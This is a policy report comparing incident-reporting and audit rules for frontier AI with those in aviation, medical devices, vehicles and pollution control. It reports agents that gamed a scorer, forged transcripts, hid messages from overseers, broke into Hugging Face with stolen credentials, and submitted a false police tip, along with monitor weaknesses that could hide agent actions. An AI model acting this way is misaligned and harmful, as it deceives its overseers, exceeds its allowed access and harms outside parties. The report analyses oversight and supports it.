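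Until 2019 the FDA also let certain manufacturers file summaries of known problems in a database that was hidden from the public and that doctors could not search. Kaiser Health News found that in 2016 companies publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public record before choosing a stapler would have badly underestimated how often they malfunctioned. The FDA has since released the data.

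### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting near-miss reports the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA's analysts remove names before they share a report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and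 says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. NASA also warns against using the reports to calculate how often a type of incident happens, because people choose whether to file them.

Near-miss records help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024. It found that a commercial aircraft and a helicopter had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were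 less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had access to this information before the crash and had left the helicopter route open.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems. Companies had to report a crash even if no one had determined that the technology was at fault, which avoids one of the hardest judgements in reporting. They originally had one day to report serious crashes, and NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025.

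NHTSA's first release of driver-assistance data covered 392 crashes over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these counts, which were not adjusted for miles driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals often learn of a crash only when a customer complains. A company that monitors its products closely can therefore look more dangerous than one that does not, and the same would be true of AI developers.

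Companies can also file a report that leaves out the worst part of an incident. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month, and in 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and a separate $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Regulators could establish what happened because there was video. An Illinois official who had only a short and plain statement from an AI developer would find a similar omission much harder to detect.

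### The Hugging Face break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

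In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Some agents found they could leave messages for each other on a server that OpenAI used to supply software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

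Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without hacking the targets. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They looked for ways to fool it, and some hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how it worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. They didn't need to do any of this even to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

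Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first message-board entry to May 12, during training. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realise its significance. They rebuilt the package server, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board by July 8.

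Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. Agents then moved further into OpenAI's own network until a security alert on July 19. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI (2026) later updated that disclosure to report that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

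OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate, but they had far less freedom than the NTSB has after a plane crash. The three researchers spent six days on the premises, unpaid. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which left out the message boards in May and the later takeover of its own systems. It could also remove non-public information, although the researchers said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI models to analyse them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

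### Would the Illinois law have required a report?

The Illinois duty takes effect at the start of 2027, so it was not in force in July 2026. Applying it to the break-in is still useful because its definition of a critical safety incident is nearly identical to the one in California's SB 53, which was in force. The table also includes SB 3261, the broader Illinois bill that did not become law, as worded in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

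| Clause | Illinois SB 315 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Not met: the access or theft must result in death or injury | Probably not met: no injury needed, but OpenAI's timeline mentions no access to weights |
| Catastrophic harm | Probably not met: "harm" from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not met: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
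| Loss of control | Not met: must cause death or injury | Probably met: materially increased catastrophic risk is enough |
| Deception | Arguable | Arguable, on nearly the same wording |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 15 days after discovery |

The catastrophic-harm clause in SB 315 covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" but doesn't state how much harm. Reading it to cover any harm, however small, is a stretch, since a risk of $1 billion in damage has hardly materialised if the damage is a small fraction of that. Somebody could still argue for that reading in the case of the break-in, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

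Only the deception clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, could plausibly have required a report. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made one command appear in the record while another ran. The cases they saw were small tests. In the agents' written reasoning, the purpose of altering transcripts was always to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

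Tricking a scorer is arguably deception "against the frontier developer", because the scorer is part of OpenAI's own test and a false transcript also misleads human readers. OpenAI could dispute this. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also obtained a signing key for the package server on July 13 and forged administrator credentials. Forging credentials to get past a company's access controls fits the clause better than the transcript tests do.

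The clause excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack an assigned target. It wasn't designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that it deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see how far they could go, and that hacking involves some trickery. This defence would not cover the activity in May, which took place in training.

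The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Those statements would be awkward to explain away in court. However, the agents had a very narrow aim, and nobody was hurt. A cautious developer would have filed a report, but one that did not would have had a reasonable argument on each of these points.

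Even if the clause applied, it is unclear when the 72 hours would have started. OpenAI knew of the break-in by July 20, but much of the evidence of deception came from transcripts that investigators studied in late July and August. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May. The Act does not specify whether a company counts as having learned something when one team knows it but the people responsible for incidents do not.

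SB 3261 handles the case better, because its loss-of-control clause doesn't depend on deception or injury and has no exception for evaluations. It would also have required large chatbot providers to report within 15 days any child's death or injury linked to their chatbot. Its weakness is that it allows slow reporting. OpenAI could have waited until August 4 to tell the state about an attack that Hugging Face announced on July 16.

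### A similar gap in Europe

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* (a model combined with other parts such as an interface) that leads to any of the harms it lists. The legislators wrote that definition for products like medical software and did not write another when they added the chapter on models. If a thief copies a model's weights from a server, no system has malfunctioned, and the theft has not yet led to any of the listed harms.

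The OpenAI agents were arguably systems, since each combined a model with tools and a virtual computer. The break-in would also have had to cause one of the listed harms, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The agents obtained some private data, so a breach of data-protection law is the most likely way to meet that requirement, but this would depend on whose data it was.

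The Commission's 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills much of this gap. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, including one in which the weights leave the company's control. They must then submit further reports, including an analysis of the cause. But the code is voluntary, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers research models that a company never puts on the market.

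### Anthropic's late discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations for similar problems. Anthropic began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all of the evaluations the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

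A wider search brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case it attacked a real company's website in four runs. Other developers may well use the same suppliers, so a quick warning about this error could have been as useful to them as United's warning would have been to TWA.

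On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more incidents, involving government and other websites. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not mention forms.

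The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". No detective ever saw the tip because it had gone to spam.

Of this 81-day delay, 72 days passed before Anthropic learned of the tip and nine passed after. A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened the delay by six days at most, because the deadline under such rules runs from when a company learns of an incident. To shorten the first 72 days, regulators would need to require companies to monitor their models and search their records regularly. The tip would not have qualified as a critical safety incident in Illinois or California.

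In a second case, Claude submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Anthropic told the affected agencies and briefed the White House, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The OpenAI agents had kept working on impossible tasks in a similar way, with far worse results. A regulator with both companies' reports might have spotted the pattern, but neither company had a clear legal duty to file a report.

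### California's first year

Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They usually have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The office keeps the reports confidential and must publish its first anonymised summary by January 1, 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many reports, if any, it has received.

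Public information suggests that the number is small. The state decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, and the other known incidents were less serious. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold for this reason. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty.

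The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists wider incident reporting and state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency among them. Most of the recommendations would need legislation to become binding. If the January summary reports no incidents, that will mostly reflect where California set the reporting threshold, given what the companies themselves disclosed in 2026.

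### Too many reports, lawsuits and secrets

One objection to a lower threshold is that officials would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. AI models misbehave in small ways all the time, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* alone documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. The FDA's experience with more than a million device reports a year suggests that the concern is reasonable.

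NHTSA's order offers a reasonable answer by requiring quick reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of some others. An AI regulator could ask for prompt notice whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, and for a monthly table of minor cases. A regulator could have handled prompt reports of Anthropic's four cyber incidents. METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how to sort incident reports as one of the choices California still has to make.

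Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. This worry is realistic, since a non-profit group and the state of California have both sued OpenAI over the break-in. Illinois exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the Act leaves existing legal remedies intact and does not stop the Attorney General from using a report in a lawsuit. Outside investigators can also worry about discouraging disclosure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting researchers in, though they stood by their conclusions.

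Illinois could borrow the aviation rule and promise not to fine developers for near misses they report promptly. But NASA's system protects individual pilots, while an AI law would protect a large company that may have saved money on containment, so the exceptions for accidents, crimes and recent violations would also be worth copying. People harmed could still sue, and a company that kept letting its agents escape would lose the protection. Individual employees probably need protection most. Illinois already bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

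Reports can also contain secrets that would help attackers or competitors. The OpenAI agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and publishing the details before the supplier had fixed them would have been reckless. OpenAI told the supplier first, which is normal practice in computer security. It also limited the outside investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. They paraphrased other passages, and their report still explains clearly how the attack developed.

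Confidentiality is harmful when it keeps a warning from people who could use it, as the stapler database did. NASA avoids this by removing names and sending the lesson to everyone who flies or maintains the same equipment. Removing names would work less well with only a handful of frontier developers, since rivals could often guess who was involved. A state could still send every developer a short technical warning within days, such as "check whether your evaluation supplier has left internet access on", and keep the full report confidential.

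## Do independent audits find what companies would not disclose?

Independent audits can find what companies would not disclose, but usually only when the auditor checks the facts directly and doesn't lose business by reporting them. Under most audit laws, including the new ones in Illinois and California, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

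### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

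*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of an alternative, run with the regulator's cooperation. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. About half entered a reformed system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), while the other plants reported paying about 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate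 half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Some of the auditors probably never took the measurements, since an audit was usually priced below what it cost to collect and analyse the samples.

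Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit in the old system and about 5% in the reformed one. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for going slightly over the limit, but such measures made up more than 70% of its actions against plants polluting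 at more than ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reporting. It depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effect shrank by a third to a half. They had reason to think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had poor records and other samples from them were also far above average.

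### Why the reforms came as a package

The trial can't show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed to the improvement, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would not have produced useful estimates. The researchers also expected some of the parts to fail alone. An auditor who earns more but is never checked can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If plants can still choose their auditors, back-checks do little to stop auditors from winning customers by being known as lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor still can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work.

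When the accuracy bonuses began, pollution readings in the reformed group's audits rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This is some separate evidence on the effect of the bonuses, but all the assigned auditors became eligible at the same time, so another change between the two years could have contributed to the rise.

A frontier AI regulator could copy most of this design, though back-checks would deter auditors less because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Suppose a pollution auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading has a one-in-five chance of a back-check. The chance that all ten escape is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An AI auditor who falsified one result for each of only two clients would escape 0.8^2, or 64%, of the time. The regulator would therefore need to recheck part of every audit.

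AI audits are also harder to recheck. The engineering colleges could take a reading at the same outlet with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar result. A second AI auditor could rerun a hacking test or inspect the same access logs, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether a developer's monitoring would catch a model that hid its abilities.

### Breast implants and Facebook

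Even an auditor who wants to be accurate can miss a serious fault if nobody has asked for the right check. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, made eight visits, all announced in advance, to Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors. French regulators discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

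TÜV Rheinland's task was to assess PIP's quality-management system and the design documents for its implants, and it did not test the implants. A German patient who sued the company argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that an auditor in this role had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on any evidence that a device might break the rules. A French appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. European law now requires unannounced audits of the makers of such implants at least once every five years.

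In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about privacy. The settlement order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to judge whether the company's privacy controls were appropriate and worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection.

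The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the scale in 2018, when Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The published copy of PwC's assessment is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether PwC knew. The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in a 2018 paper that assessments under FTC orders often rely on statements by the company's own management, which makes them much weaker than the word "audit" suggests.

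The FTC's right to approve Facebook's assessor was evidently not enough. After fining the company $5 billion in 2019, the FTC imposed a new order that requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and forbids it to rely primarily on management's assertions. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta, as the company is now called, disputed the FTC's wider accusations. The new instructions may well explain why the second assessor found more, though the two assessors examined different years and the privacy programme had grown considerably.

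### Large platforms and hiring software

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most extensive record of compulsory audits in digital regulation. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and most of their first audit reports came out in November 2024.

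The independence rules are stricter than California's. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the following 12. It can't accept a fee that depends on the result. It must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a negative conclusion about any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Several of the first audits ended with a negative opinion. So auditors will sometimes fail a company that pays them, at least when the rules are specific, the reports are public and the failure concerns one duty among dozens.

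The audits are probably less informative about whether a platform is safe. The Act requires companies to assess "systemic" risks, such as harm to children and elections, but there is no agreed measure of how well they must do this. Companies give the auditor the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, so the auditor may start from the company's idea of what is good enough.

The Commission's case against X shows that an investigator with legal powers can find violations without an audit. The Commission announced provisional findings in July 2024, four months before the first audits were published, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. The violations concerned X's verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The case doesn't show that X's auditor missed them.

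Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The audit doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability, or whether the tool picks good workers, and the employer doesn't have to stop using a tool that does badly.

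In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each of the other 373 employers broke the law, read it narrowly or had no such software. An employer whose audit looks bad also has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

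The city did little to find out. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The low number is unsurprising, because job applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

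Illinois avoids part of this problem by tying its audit duty to training compute and revenue, which are harder to dispute than whether software "substantially assists" a manager. Officials will also notice if a large frontier developer fails to publish a report, because there are only a few of them.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an AI audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate this. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about one system only. At the higher levels, they accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them and examine more of the organisation.

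The paper recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

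On this scale, no audit can yet reliably expose the AI equivalent of PIP. Whistleblowers and inspectors with legal powers matter more as a result, since a determined company may be able to fool even a good auditor.

They want auditors to have access that goes far beyond testing a finished model. Auditors should be able to interview staff and see the model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company allocates computing power and what its safety committees decided. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company can't share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust that system.

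Auditors should also choose their own measures instead of confirming that a company passed the tests it picked. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors independent through standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and suggest that insurers, investors and philanthropists fund separate checks on audit quality.

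They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the company audits they reviewed in their 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and weak evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. It is still a high rate for a mature profession with clear standards, and AI auditing is a newer field that doesn't have clear standards yet.

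Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or perform these audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth. But their claim that the two upper levels are out of reach does little to promote the audits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A series of reviews by METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is the closest thing to a public record of frontier audits. Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of several. These reviews are narrower than a full audit, but they show what an outside expert can add to a company's own account.

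Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) The company also thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. It lists several ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low".

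Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public one, and did not examine the models or interview the people who ran the safeguards.

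Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. If so, each more capable model weakens the company's argument that the risk is low, and the company will need a different argument before its models can cause a catastrophe.

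Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. They had also read examples withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. The outside reviewers corrected this without revealing the examples, which is the sort of thing an audit is for. Anthropic deserves some credit, because it had the right to block the review or redact any part of it and did neither.

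An earlier METR review was blunter about a different risk. Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) saw additional non-public material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Its criticism of the argument does not imply that it thought the risk was high.

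For the August report, METR got much deeper access to evidence on the same risk. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have prompted this statement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

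With deeper access, METR made a more specific criticism, which an outsider could not easily have made. The access may explain the difference, although two reviews of different subjects are very little evidence of that. The Facebook case fits this explanation, since the assessor found more after the FTC told it to stop relying on management.

### Faults found while preparing for an outsider

Companies can also find faults because they know an outsider is about to look. In its first search for cyber incidents, in July, Anthropic found only three of the four now known, because the AI agents it used missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found these records in August while collecting material to share with METR. The records contained the fourth incident, which had gone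 unnoticed since January.

METR didn't discover this incident, so a count of what outside reviewers find would exclude it and understate how useful audits are. The incident also shows how much an auditor's result depends on the records the company provides. If METR had received only the first set of records, it could have checked them perfectly and still missed the January incident.

Between July 21 and August 11, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security limits and act with all of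 a user's permissions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its safeguards in live use, but they had not checked the fixes.

Two researchers with three weeks of access found serious weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed or not fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. A customer deciding whether to trust the monitoring would not know how much the summary left out.

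### Who controls what the public reads

The terms of these reviews varied, even though METR took part in all three.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could block the review or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| Anthropic, automated research | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
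| OpenAI, monitoring of agents | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's premises and devices | Could redact sensitive information; the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |

An auditor's right to say that a company has redacted evidence is valuable and burdens the company very little. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can't examine the evidence, but they know it exists and can give the published part less weight. Legislators could give every frontier auditor the same right without forcing companies to publish secrets.

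METR is also unusual in not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies largely on donations, although companies have given it free access to their models. It can therefore criticise a developer without losing a fee, but a developer that disliked a review could refuse the next one.

Developers can also decline a voluntary audit from the start. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could get out of control. All four had agreed to take part, but companies that volunteer are probably not representative of the industry. The best reason for an audit law may be that it covers companies that would never have volunteered.

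### The Illinois and California audits

Given this record, the audit clauses in Illinois and California share a serious weakness, because the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Illinois bans pay that depends on the results, which blocks one way Gujarat's plants could buy leniency. The version of Adam's Law likely to apply has no such ban. Neither state stops a company from choosing an auditor known to be lenient and rehiring it, as Gujarat's plants could also do.

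The small number of clients could make this worse. An audit firm with three frontier developers as customers might lose a third of its income from this work if one left. But Duflo and colleagues note that a market with a few prominent audit firms can give each a stronger reason to protect its reputation, although they doubt that reputation alone is enough. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's misleading accounts despite having an excellent reputation to protect.

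Neither clause provides for anything like the back-checks. A regulator could pay a second auditor to repeat part of each audit, or plant known faults to see whether the first auditor finds them. Checking audits would be easier in California, where many of the child-safety rules are specific. The Attorney General could hire a firm to open accounts as 13-year-olds on a random selection of chatbots, time the sessions and compare the results with the operators' audits. In Illinois, a second auditor would have to repeat interviews and reread internal records, which would cost much more.

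The Illinois audit also covers only the developer's compliance with its own framework and the Act. That would include some of what METR looked at, such as whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, provided that the threshold is in the framework. But METR's most worrying conclusion was that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without considering whether those tests could find anything. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system without testing an implant.

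Even an accurate report may not change much unless somebody acts on it. The plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were the ones that faced closure. The fines in Illinois are too small to worry a large developer much. Publishing the report might have more effect than the fines, since customers, insurers and investors can read it, provided the redactions leave enough useful information.

### The case for starting with compliance

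The defence of compliance audits is that they are feasible now. There is no agreed safety standard for frontier models, so if a law required auditors to certify safety, each would have to invent its own. Lawyers, accountants and security specialists already know how to check whether a company did what it promised. These checks also require developers to keep records and name the people responsible, which any more ambitious audit would need as well.

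A compliance audit makes a published framework harder to ignore. Without one, a developer can promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, skip the test before a rushed release, and count on nobody finding out. An auditor with access to the test records would probably notice. Audits matter most for developers that do not already invite outsiders in. They would also train more people to understand both auditing and frontier models, which very few people now do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that most of the industry start with AAL-1. They see a danger that audits become a checkbox exercise, but do not consider it a reason to wait.

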